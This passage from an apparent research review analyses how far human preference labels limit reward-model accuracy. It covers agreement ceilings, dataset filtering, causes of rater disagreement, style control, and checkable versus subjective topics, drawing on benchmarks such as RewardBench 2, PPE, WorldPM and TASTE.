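| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

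On RewardBench 2, where most questions have one right answer, the models' scores span 25 points. On everyday questions, all the models score between 60% and 69%. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that people have no unified preferences on such questions and split roughly 70 to 30.

Much of the difference in spread comes from how the questions are scored. If comparisons are independent, as assumed before, scores of 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2's four-way questions correspond to pairwise scores of about 84% and 94%. That ten-point spread is hardly wider than the nine points on everyday questions. But accuracy is still higher on RewardBench 2, and a better model helps more there. Errors fall by nearly two thirds from the bottom to the top of the range, compared with only about a fifth on everyday questions. The three models that lead on RewardBench 2 also lead on everyday questions,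 so accuracy there had not clearly stopped rising when Jia and colleagues measured it.

These Arena data also contain only one vote per pair, so they don't directly show how often voters would have disagreed. Jia and colleagues offer two indirect signs. Two annotators reread 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. This makes disagreement likely but doesn't establish it, since people can all prefer the better of two acceptable answers. Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o suggest reasons why someone might prefer each answer, and sorted the reasons into two groups by meaning. Which group a reason fell into was unrelated to whether its answer had won. For example, some votes favoured detail and others favoured brevity. But the same person may want detail about a medical symptom and brevity in a birthday message, so conflicting reasons across different questions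 don't necessarily mean that people disagree about any one question.

GPT-4.1 picked the winner about 95% of the time when told which standard to apply. That accuracy is weak evidence of how predictable the votes are, because GPT-4o had seen the same two answers when it wrote the standards. A standard such as "prefers a concise reply" almost identifies the winner when one answer is short and the other long.

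### Why agreement is not the ceiling

Both groups compare model accuracy with the rate at which people agree, but the two measure different things. The agreement rate is based on two people's choices, each of which can vary, while a model can pick the more popular answer every time.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of people prefer the first answer in a pair. Two people drawn at random agree if both prefer the first or both prefer the second, which has probability

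$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The best possible predictor always names the more popular answer, and matches one randomly drawn person with probability

$$\max(q,\,1-q)$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. If the label is the majority vote of three people, the best predictor does even better, because a majority of three is more likely than a single person to pick the popular answer.

| Share preferring the popular answer | Agreement between two people | Best accuracy against one person | Best accuracy against a majority of three |
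|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% |

The table also shows a problem with the 70-to-30 reading of everyday questions. If every pair split raters 70 to 30, two raters would agree only 58% of the time. Yet Jia and colleagues support this reading by citing agreement of 70% to 80% in other preference datasets. If every pair were equally contested, 70% agreement would require a split of about 82 to 18, and 80% agreement a split of about 89 to 11.

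Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, also showed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with one another. Two simulated annotators labelled examples at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35, because it learned the underlying tendency without copying the randomness. The paper also cites an earlier review that found the same pattern in 20 real systems across six papers. In the simulations, a model could still fall below human agreement if it lacked information that the annotators used. Agreement and model performance had a correlation of 0.48, so low agreement is a reason to expect lower accuracy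 even though it sets no upper limit.

### What 71.4% agreement allows

A single agreement rate is compatible with many ceilings, because it doesn't reveal how the disagreement is spread over pairs. Lv and colleagues don't work out the range, but it follows from their agreement figure if experts vote independently and come from one pool. Write $d$ for the margin on a pair, the popular answer's share minus the other's, so that a 70-to-30 split has a margin of 0.4. With bars for averages over all pairs,

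$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+\overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling against one rater} = \frac{1+\overline{d}}{2}$$

$$\text{ceiling against a majority of three} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{3\,\overline{d}-\overline{d^3}}{4}$$

If two raters agree 71.4% of the time, the average squared margin is 0.428, which is also the value of kappa. The ceiling depends on other averages, so the agreement rate only gives a range for it, and two extreme cases set the ends of that range.

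If experts are unanimous on 42.8% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best predictor gets all the unanimous pairs right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 71.4%. Agreement between experts sets the limit here, whether the label comes from one expert or from three. If instead every pair is equally contested, with about 83% of experts on one side, the best predictor matches a single expert 83% of the time and a majority of three 92% of the time.

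The labels in this dataset are majority votes of three raters, so the ceiling on accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. With a ceiling of 71%, the system's accuracy of 65.7% would be nearly as good as possible and 83% of its errors would be unavoidable, but with a ceiling of 92%, only 23% would be. The conclusion that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs holds only if the ceiling is close to 71%.

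Telling the two extreme cases apart requires more votes on each pair, not more pairs. Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, but with three votes per pair, that share follows from the agreement rate, so it is the same in both cases.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between topics. If disagreement is spread over pairs similarly in law and arts, the difference in kappa implies that law's ceiling is five to eight points higher. This is large enough to matter but smaller than the 13-point gap between legal advice and baking on Reddit. If the spread differs, arts could even have the higher ceiling. Its ceiling could be 89% if all its pairs are equally contested, while law's could be 75% if its pairs are either unanimous or evenly split.

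Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, ran into the same difficulty with emotion labels for short texts. The main dataset averaged 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita defines the ceiling for predicting a single annotator's label as the average probability of the most common label, and distinguishes it from the ceilings for majority labels and for predicted distributions. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated share of a classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, though a share cannot exceed 1. The only claim that held up under every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

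Treating three observed votes as the true division of opinion overstates agreement. If three people vote by tossing coins, the true division is 50-50, but the average majority is 75%, because they are unanimous a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. For the research reports, this method gives an accuracy ceiling of 86% against a single expert, higher than the 83% that the agreement rate allows.

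The accuracy ceiling also rises with the number of votes behind each label. If 60% of readers prefer one comment and 101 of them vote directly between the two, the majority picks that comment about 98% of the time. Disagreement among readers therefore limits accuracy less on forum threads with many voters than on votes from Arena. However, Reddit scores are not head-to-head votes, and the Stanford dataset admitted comments with scores as low as 2, so many of its labels may depend on a few readers.

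### Five designers and two ceilings

Graphic design has a dataset with more votes per pair. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers in two groups of five and had each group compare images from four image generators. The designers compared the images on nine criteria, including colour harmony, mood and spatial accuracy, with 80 requests for each criterion. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small preference model on the results.

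| Vote | Share of pairs | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60.2% |

Overall, the model matched the designers' majority choice on 61.1% of pairs. Two designers agreed with each other less often, on about 58% of pairs, judging by the vote splits.

Zhu and colleagues propose two ceilings. They describe the first, 74.1%, as the rate at which one designer matches the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the size of the majority by five, which counts the designer's own vote. When the designers split 3–2 on a pair, the formula gives 60%. If the designer's own vote is excluded, a designer in the majority is compared with a 2–2 tie, and a designer in the minority disagrees with three of the other four. If a tie counts as half a match, the rate on these pairs is 30%, and the overall figure falls from 74.1% to about 60%.

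The second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect predictor gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. But lopsided votes can arise by luck. If five designers chose by tossing coins, they would split 5–0 or 4–1 on 37.5% of pairs. Both formulas would then give a ceiling of 69%, although no predictor could do better than 50%.

Five votes per pair allow a better estimate than three. On the same assumptions as before, the divisions of opinion that could have produced these splits put the ceiling on agreement with a majority of five between 70% and 81%. Both published figures happen to fall inside this range, which is about half as wide as the one for research reports. The model scores clearly below 70%.

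Disagreement among the designers is severe, but the model still falls well short of the limit that disagreement sets. This is clearest on the pairs where all five designers chose the same image. The model was wrong on more than a third of them, while the same calculation implies that the best predictor would get at least 90% right, even allowing for a few votes that were unanimous by chance. The model therefore missed something the designers could see. Nine existing systems, including one trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, did worse, and none exceeded 54.3% accuracy overall.

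As expected, two designers agreed more often on whether an image rendered the requested text correctly (about 61% of the time) than on colour harmony (about 55%).

### How filtering hides disagreement

Published agreement figures can also look nearly perfect in every domain if the dataset's creators filter out disagreement first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (one answer is much better) to 3 (the other is much better). It kept the three ratings closest to one another. If even those were more than two points apart, it dropped the pair as too subjective or as one where raters had missed something. It also dropped any pair in which a rater found neither answer valid.

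| Domain | Pairs kept | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Coding | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.857 |

The similar kappas for general requests and code may not mean that people agree equally about both, because the rule would produce high agreement from almost any ratings. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three must choose the same one, so the three closest votes always agree perfectly. A domain with many contested pairs would lose more of them, but the remaining pairs would have much the same kappa as those from any other domain.

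Weighted kappa is also lenient. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so two raters who each find a different answer slightly better lower it far less than two who each find a different answer much better. That is reasonable for measuring the consistency of ratings, but for pairwise accuracy both cases count equally as disagreements about the winner.

HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, gives a rough idea of how filtering affects measured agreement. Its weighted kappa was 0.878 after the same kind of filtering, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.389 without filtering. Filtering can't account for the whole difference, because the unfiltered figure comes from separate helpfulness scores for each answer and the filtered one from direct comparisons. Even so, the filtered figures are not good evidence that disagreement is the same in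 all domains. The share of pairs dropped from each domain would be more informative.

Filtering a test set to the pairs that raters agreed about also raises the highest accuracy a model can reach on it. The same model may look much more accurate on the filtered set than on the full set.

### Why raters disagree

Whether a ceiling is permanent depends on why raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* examines individual ratings from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. After excluding pairs on which raters had at most slight preferences, it found that raters disagreed about the winner in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Three of its researchers then sorted 50 disputed pairs from each dataset by apparent cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

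| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
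| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect real differences in what people want rather than carelessness. The sample is small, so a share near 40% has a standard error of about seven points. The three researchers also judged the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.59.

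If the table is roughly right, disagreement between raters doesn't easily explain the gaps between topics. The most common cause of disagreement is length, which people can disagree about on any subject. A cause that lowers the ceiling on accuracy by the same amount everywhere can't make preferences harder to predict for baking than for law. Disagreement over taste in creative writing does depend on the topic, and disagreement over safety probably does too. Disagreement over errors might as well, if raters spot them more easily in some subjects.

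Some of these ceilings also apply only to a model that knows nothing about the reader. When a request has two reasonable readings, each rater picks the answer that fits one of them, and a model that knew which one the person meant could predict the choice. A model that knew a reader liked short answers could predict that reader's choice in many disputes about length. Inoshita points out that a ceiling is always specific to a group of annotators, a set of instructions, a context and a list of labels.

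Other disagreements seem to go away when people talk. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review an OpenAI dataset of comparisons between summaries, in which annotators agreed 72% of the time overall. When the researchers who built the dataset discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that increase may have come from people giving way to a persuasive colleague. But if much of it came from pointing out errors or omissions that someone had missed, the original disagreement came partly from inattention, and more careful labeling would raise the limit on prediction accuracy.

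Zhu and colleagues tried to determine whether their designers disagreed because of individual noise or because they belonged to factions with different tastes. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers the first image to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Random voting would produce a cycle on about 21% of requests, while the designers produced one on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude from these low rates that there were no factions, but the test can't rule out two factions. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite one, the majority always follows the larger group and no cycle can appear.

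Disagreement can make a model worse as well as limit the score it can reach. Gooding and Mansoor trained preference models with 13 billion parameters on four sets of 2,000 summary pairs, chosen by how far annotators agreed. The model trained on the most disputed pairs learned more slowly and ended with the lowest accuracy. The model trained on the full range of agreement did best, ahead of the one trained only on the pairs with the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that near-unanimous pairs often differ in obvious ways and teach a model only superficial distinctions. Discarding every contested pair may therefore remove useful training data as well as noise.

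### Predicting the spread of opinion

If people really want different things, a model could predict how opinion divides instead of picking one winner. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes this argument for classifiers in general. They already output a probability for each label, so training them on the full distribution of annotators' choices uses information that a majority label discards.

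When raters disagree, a good prediction matches the share of people who prefer each answer. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, a model that predicts 70% is exactly right and one that predicts 99% is badly wrong, but pairwise accuracy gives them the same score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted share and the observed one, which is zero for the first model and 0.084 for the second. The method trains a group of preference models so that the share of them favouring an answer matches the share of people who do. By this measure, a contested topic isn't necessarily hard to predict, since a model can score perfectly on it without being sure which answer a given rater will prefer.

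Ordinary preference models do poorly at this task. In principle, the Bradley–Terry loss should teach them to score the two answers in a contested pair similarly. But *Diverging Preferences* found that they favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's vote. General chatbots acting as judges showed the same pattern. On MultiPref, one declared a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs with a clear human winner.

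The researchers then trained a model to fit the distribution of raters' votes. It gives each answer a mean score and a variance. The table compares it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. The AUC columns show how well each model separates contested pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
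| Bradley–Terry | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Accuracy barely changed, as one would expect, because knowing that a pair is contested doesn't help to predict the winner. The new model recognised disagreement better than before, but still only modestly well. Another version, which predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5, reached an AUC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate. These models can evidently predict from the text whether people will disagree, but not very well.

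*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts a mean and a spread, and adds two fixed reference points to training. A single bell curve can't represent two opposed camps, but the diffusion model in *Diffusion Reward Models* can predict a distribution with several peaks, and it did so more often on examples where human raters disagreed more.

All these methods learn from few ratings per pair, which makes the target unreliable. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, three raters will all agree 37% of the time, and the model will then learn from a label that shows no disagreement.

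## The view that checkable answers make preferences easier to learn

Preferences may be easier to learn on topics with verifiable answers, where people who disagree can check who is right. For example, two people can settle a disagreement about a sum by doing it again, but they have no such procedure for a disagreement about a poem.

A checkable answer could make preferences easier to learn by giving raters a common standard. Their labels should then vary less, which should raise the highest accuracy a model can reach. A checkable answer could also give the model a more stable pattern to learn, because a wrong integral is wrong for every reader, while a taste for short answers may hold on one website and not on another. If this is right, accuracy should be higher on checkable topics, and it should keep rising with larger models and more data after it has levelled off on other topics.

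The claim about raters is weaker than it looks, because a fact leads raters to agree only if they check it. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, several raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and separately for correctness. According to *Diffusion Reward Models*, the correctness scores were at least two points apart on 42.0% of answers, almost as many as the 43.5% for helpfulness. Raters may have let one overall impression decide both scores, or they may have lacked the time or knowledge to check the facts.

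### Correctness pairs and human-choice pairs

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains both kinds of label. One half consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 Arena visitors, who chose between answers from 20 chatbots. The accuracy figures exclude ties.

The other half uses automatic marking instead of voters. Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing tests: MATH (mathematics), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions). They had a chatbot answer each question 32 times and dropped most questions that it got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. From each remaining question they drew five pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

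The two answers in a correctness pair come from the same chatbot, so they tend to be alike in length and tone, and the model has to find the actual error. The answers in an Arena pair come from two chatbots and can differ in any respect. Correctness pairs may therefore be harder because their answers are more alike, whatever the subject.

Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but ordinary voters may not. The group trained nine versions of one chatbot, each with a different preference model, and collected 12,190 votes on them. A preference model's accuracy on human votes predicted its chatbot's popularity better than its accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones did, although nine models is a small sample.

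Because the Arena votes include questions on mathematics and code, they also show whether a checkable subject makes votes easier to predict.

| Model | All votes | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several chatbots judging together | 68.6% | 73.6% | 68.0% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 61.0% |

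The combined judges were five points more accurate on mathematics than overall, and the largest preference model was two points more accurate. The two small models were slightly less accurate on mathematics than overall. The mathematics figures have a standard error of about one point. A right answer seems to make votes easier to predict only for a model that can work out which answer is right. No model was clearly more accurate on code than overall, although code is just as checkable as mathematics.

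### Fifteen million votes from StackExchange

Researchers have to repeat the same training at several sizes to see whether accuracy on checkable topics keeps growing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, did this with about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of moderated question-and-answer sites that had given better results than Reddit and Quora in a smaller trial. For each question, they took two replies with different net votes and labelled the one with more votes as the winner, counting acceptance by the person who asked as an extra vote. Most of StackExchange's content is about programming or mathematics, but models trained only on pairs from its mathematics site learned roughly as much about general preferences as models trained on pairs from the whole network.

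The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters with the Bradley–Terry loss, using each pair once. During training, they measured the loss on twelve test sets from other sources, which they sorted into three groups.

| Group | What the labels record | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Which answer has no planted error, digression or omission | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
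| Objective (6 sets) | Which answer is correct, in mathematics, code, knowledge or following instructions | No improvement | Falls weakly on some sets, rises on others | Loss falls on every set |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Choices by Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by about the same fraction. The seven-billion-parameter model improved a little on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, but its loss rose on GPQA and on a harder set of coding problems. On the subjective sets, the loss soon leveled off or began to rise.

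These results fit the prediction, but the adversarial sets complicate it because they also have a right answer. In those sets, unlike the objective ones, a careful reader can often spot the flaw without solving a problem. Small models improved on the adversarial sets and failed on the ones that call for mathematics or science, so whether a model can find the right answer seems to matter more than whether one exists.

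The flat curves on the subjective sets are harder to interpret, because the disagreement view also predicts nearly flat curves. If every pair split people 70 to 30, no model could get its average loss below 0.61, and guessing already gives 0.69. But this lower limit can't explain why the loss would rise.

The curves also depend on whether one group's preferences carry over to another. Wang and colleagues trained their models on StackExchange votes and tested them on the choices of Arena visitors, NVIDIA's annotators and GPT-4. A correct program is correct for every group, but the groups may have different tastes, so more StackExchange votes could stop improving predictions even if Arena visitors were perfectly consistent.

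Fine-tuning results give some support to this second reading. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the StackExchange stage first. The StackExchange stage raised accuracy on Arena votes by 0.8 to 1.9 points, so the model had learned something useful about human choices that the flat loss curves did not show. The gains on MATH pairs were larger, at 3.7 to 7.2 points.

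### Correcting for style

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the stagnation to style. On a held-out sample of StackExchange pairs, their model was very early in training 82% accurate when the winning reply was the longer one, but only 57% accurate when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy stayed roughly level when the longer reply won and rose steadily when the shorter one did. The model thus learned to favor longer replies first and spent most of its training learning when not to. Larger models and longer training further weakened the link between length and score.

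Relying less on length is an improvement by StackExchange's standards, but it lowers accuracy on tests whose raters prefer longer answers. In PPE, the combined chatbot judges were the most accurate predictor of Arena votes overall, but they were right only 55% of the time when visitors had chosen the shorter answer.

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to each subjective test set. Write $D$ for the difference between the model's scores for two answers, and $Z_1$ to $Z_4$ for their differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The adjusted score difference is

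$$R = \alpha D + \beta_1 Z_1 + \beta_2 Z_2 + \beta_3 Z_3 + \beta_4 Z_4$$

The regression picks the weights that make the recorded labels most probable when $R$ replaces $D$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. To calculate each style difference, Wang and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalise the result. For answers of 300 and 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the length difference is 0.5 before normalising. If the model scored both answers equally and the weight on length were 1, a difference of 0.5 would raise the predicted chance that people prefer the longer answer from 50% to 62%.

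This method leaves the raters' style preferences in the labels. It adds the best-fitting style bonus to every model's scores, so a model no longer loses accuracy for giving length less weight than the raters do. The comparison without style control also fits $\alpha$ but sets the other weights to zero. Since $\alpha$ can shrink all score differences by the same factor, general overconfidence doesn't explain the difference between the two versions.

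Controlling for style changed the results substantially for Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and the change grew with model size and training data. Style had been hiding the benefit of size, since after the correction the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the seven-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

The benefit of more data did not reappear. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that StackExchange voters differ from the other raters in further ways. Style does not easily explain the HelpSteer2 results, because controlling for style changed them little, yet more data did not improve them either.

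Another experiment suggests that the criteria given to a judge matter. Wang and colleagues had their preference models choose the best of 256 answers at successive stages of training, and chatbots judged the choices on two benchmarks. Arena Hard's judge is told to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes and value concise replies. On that benchmark, the choices kept improving until the models had trained on about ten million pairs. AlpacaEval's judge only has to pick the output that is best "from a human perspective", and on that benchmark the largest model peaked after 0.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues classify both benchmarks as subjective, but Arena Hard's judge is partly testing correctness when it looks for mistakes.

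### Rewording the question or the answer

If a model has learned a stable pattern, changes that preserve meaning shouldn't affect its choice. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 26 preference models with pairs from RM-Bench, which cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. The tests used five kinds of change to the question, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five to the answers, including synonyms, extra length and translation.

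For each pair, they recorded how much the change lowered the model's predicted probability for the right answer. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether an average drop could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times and counted how often the new average was as large as the real one. They also corrected for running many tests.

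On chat pairs, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models. Replacing words with synonyms did so for 20, and typing errors in the question for 11. The models' confidence was also fragile on safety pairs. In mathematics and code, few models lost confidence and the effects were small. Zang and colleagues conclude that preference models are robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones.

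The number of pairs doesn't explain the contrast. RM-Bench has about four times as many mathematics questions as chat questions, and a larger sample makes a small drop easier to detect. But the labels "objective" and "subjective" fit the data poorly. RM-Bench's chat pairs also have a right answer, because the wrong one contains planted factual errors. Wang and colleagues use the same pairs as one of their adversarial sets, and models of every size improved on it.

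Some of the robustness may also come from low accuracy, because a model that already chooses at random has no confidence in the right answer to lose. Before style control, the seven-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned without the StackExchange stage were right on 56% to 61% of RM-Bench's code pairs and 88% to 99% of its safety pairs. If the 26 models had similar accuracy, this could explain much of the contrast between code and safety. It wouldn't explain why chat is more fragile than code, since Wang and colleagues' models were right on only 52% to 57% of the chat pairs.

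The changes may have been milder in technical subjects, because synonyms and translation alter almost every sentence of a chat answer but should leave equations and code mostly unchanged. A fairer comparison would match the pairs for initial accuracy and the share of the text that changes.

### Checkable but hard

Some of the least accurate predictions are about questions with definite answers. The table gives style-controlled accuracy for the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned after the StackExchange stage on their largest preference dataset (about 800,000 pairs).

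| Test set | Source of the label | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench reasoning | Correctness | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| MATH | Correctness | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | Correctness | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Correctness | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| IFEval (instructions) | Correctness | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| GPQA (science) | Correctness | 57.6% | 63.8% |
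| RewardBench chat | Judged quality | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| RMB helpfulness | GPT-4's choice | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| Arena votes | Visitor's choice | 66.8% | 68.9% |

The larger model's accuracy ranges from 64% to 98% on the checkable sets and from 69% to 98% on the others, so whether the answers can be checked is a poor predictor of accuracy. The size of the difference between the two answers probably matters more. RewardBench's reasoning pairs and the MATH pairs are both checkable, yet the model makes about nine times as many errors on MATH.

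Model size does help more on most of the checkable sets than on Arena votes. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters removes 30% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, 24% on MBPP-Plus and about 14% on MATH and GPQA, but only 6% on Arena votes. IFEval is the exception among the harder correctness sets, with an 8% reduction. On IFEval, as with the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, the model can't run the simple check that would show which response is correct.

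A low programming score in PPE may understate how well a preference model judges code. The longer answer is correct in only 31% of PPE's MBPP-Plus pairs. Wang and colleagues traced this to answers from the chatbot Claude 3 Haiku, where length and correctness had a correlation of −0.62, and left those answers out of their own tests. When those answers are included, a model that tends to pick longer answers can score below 50% on programming, as InternLM2-7B did with 44%.

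The 64% on GPQA and the 69% on Arena votes are similar but can't be interpreted the same way, because GPQA has an answer key. Someone who could solve every question would get every pair right, apart from any mistakes in the key. The ceiling is therefore close to 100%, and the missing 36 points reflect problems the model can't solve. Some correct answers are lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, which could mislead a model that judges the reasoning but not one that solves the problem.

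Each Arena label is a single visitor's choice, so disagreement between visitors lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach by an unknown amount. If that maximum were 75%, a model with 69% accuracy would have achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing. On GPQA, the same model has achieved little more than a quarter.

The question and two answers in a GPQA pair together determine which answer is correct, so they give a reader with unlimited computing power almost a full bit of information about the label. If this model is equally confident on every pair, its 64% accuracy corresponds to less than 0.06 bits of usable information. GPQA is closer to the encrypted messages described earlier than to a topic on which people disagree, because the information is present but the model can't extract most of it.

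The weakness shows up when a preference model has to choose among many answers. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalysed the scores that PPE published for 14 preference models, including a baseline that looks only at length. For each model and each of the five correctness tests, it compared the model's choice among 32 answers with arbitrary rules, such as always returning the seventeenth answer. The best of these rules beat the model in 30 of the 70 cases. Picking the best of 32 rules in hindsight gives the rules an advantage, since with about 500 questions the luckiest should beat the average by roughly four points. Even so, a model that loses to such a rule is at best slightly better than choosing at random.

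### Judges that work out the answer first

If checkable questions are hard only because models can't check the answers, models that reason better should improve on them quickly. An ordinary preference model produces its score in a single pass, while a reasoning judge writes out its working first. *Libra* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Its developers treated judging as a verifiable task, so they could train the judge by reinforcement learning on whether its verdicts were correct. Topics without an answer key don't offer this training signal.

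The table compares accuracy on the two halves of PPE. The figures for GPT-4o and Skywork come from *Diffusion Reward Models*, and the others from *Libra*.

| Model | Writes out reasoning | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | No | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Not specially trained to | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | No | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Libra-RM-32B | Yes | 66.5% | 77.3% |
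| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | Yes | 63.9% | 75.2% |

Accuracy rises by 14 points on correctness and by ten on human votes from the first model to the best in each column. The Libra judge leads on correctness but is about four points behind the Skywork model on votes, so judging facts and predicting people's choices are partly separate skills. The Skywork model comes close to the Libra judge on correctness without writing out any reasoning, so explicit reasoning isn't the only way to improve.

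Reasoning makes a larger difference on hard mathematics. *Libra* includes a test on problems from MATH and from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The judge classifies one answer at a time as correct or incorrect, and half the answers are correct. The best preference model without reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, was right 66.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 69.1%, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 78.8%, and Libra's mathematics judge 81.7%. That judge recognised 89% of the correct answers but only 75% of the incorrect ones, so most of its errors came from accepting wrong answers.

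Reasoning also helps judges outside mathematics and code. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small judge models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with and without a reasoning step. The largest gains came on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, in many of which one answer is sound and the other is subtly flawed. Those flaws are often checkable too, even though the topic is ordinary conversation. Whether a careful judge can find a decisive error may therefore matter more than the question's subject.

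These judges' correctness scores are averages over five subjects, so they don't show how far the gap on graduate-level science has closed. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier. Chatbots have since become much better at answering graduate-level science questions, and a current judge would probably score well above 64% on GPQA pairs.

Newer results on human votes show a similar pattern for mathematics. In 2024, the combined chatbot judges were five points more accurate on mathematics than on Arena votes overall. In the 2026 test by Li and colleagues, Arena's own preference model was 13 points more accurate on mathematics than on everyday questions. The two tests used different votes, and the newer one had few mathematics pairs, but we would expect the lead to widen if models were getting better at telling which answer is right. The same improvement should also have helped on code, but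 Arena's model had no such lead there.

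## The view that people share standards they cannot put into words

People often agree about quality without being able to say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". On this view, a topic can look unpredictable because the predictor relies on written criteria, while voters share a standard that nobody has written down.

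Adding rules doesn't always reduce disagreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

If this view is right, a model that learns from examples of people's choices should predict preferences better than one given only written criteria. The difference should be largest on the topics that seem hardest to predict.

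### Programs, written criteria and whole texts

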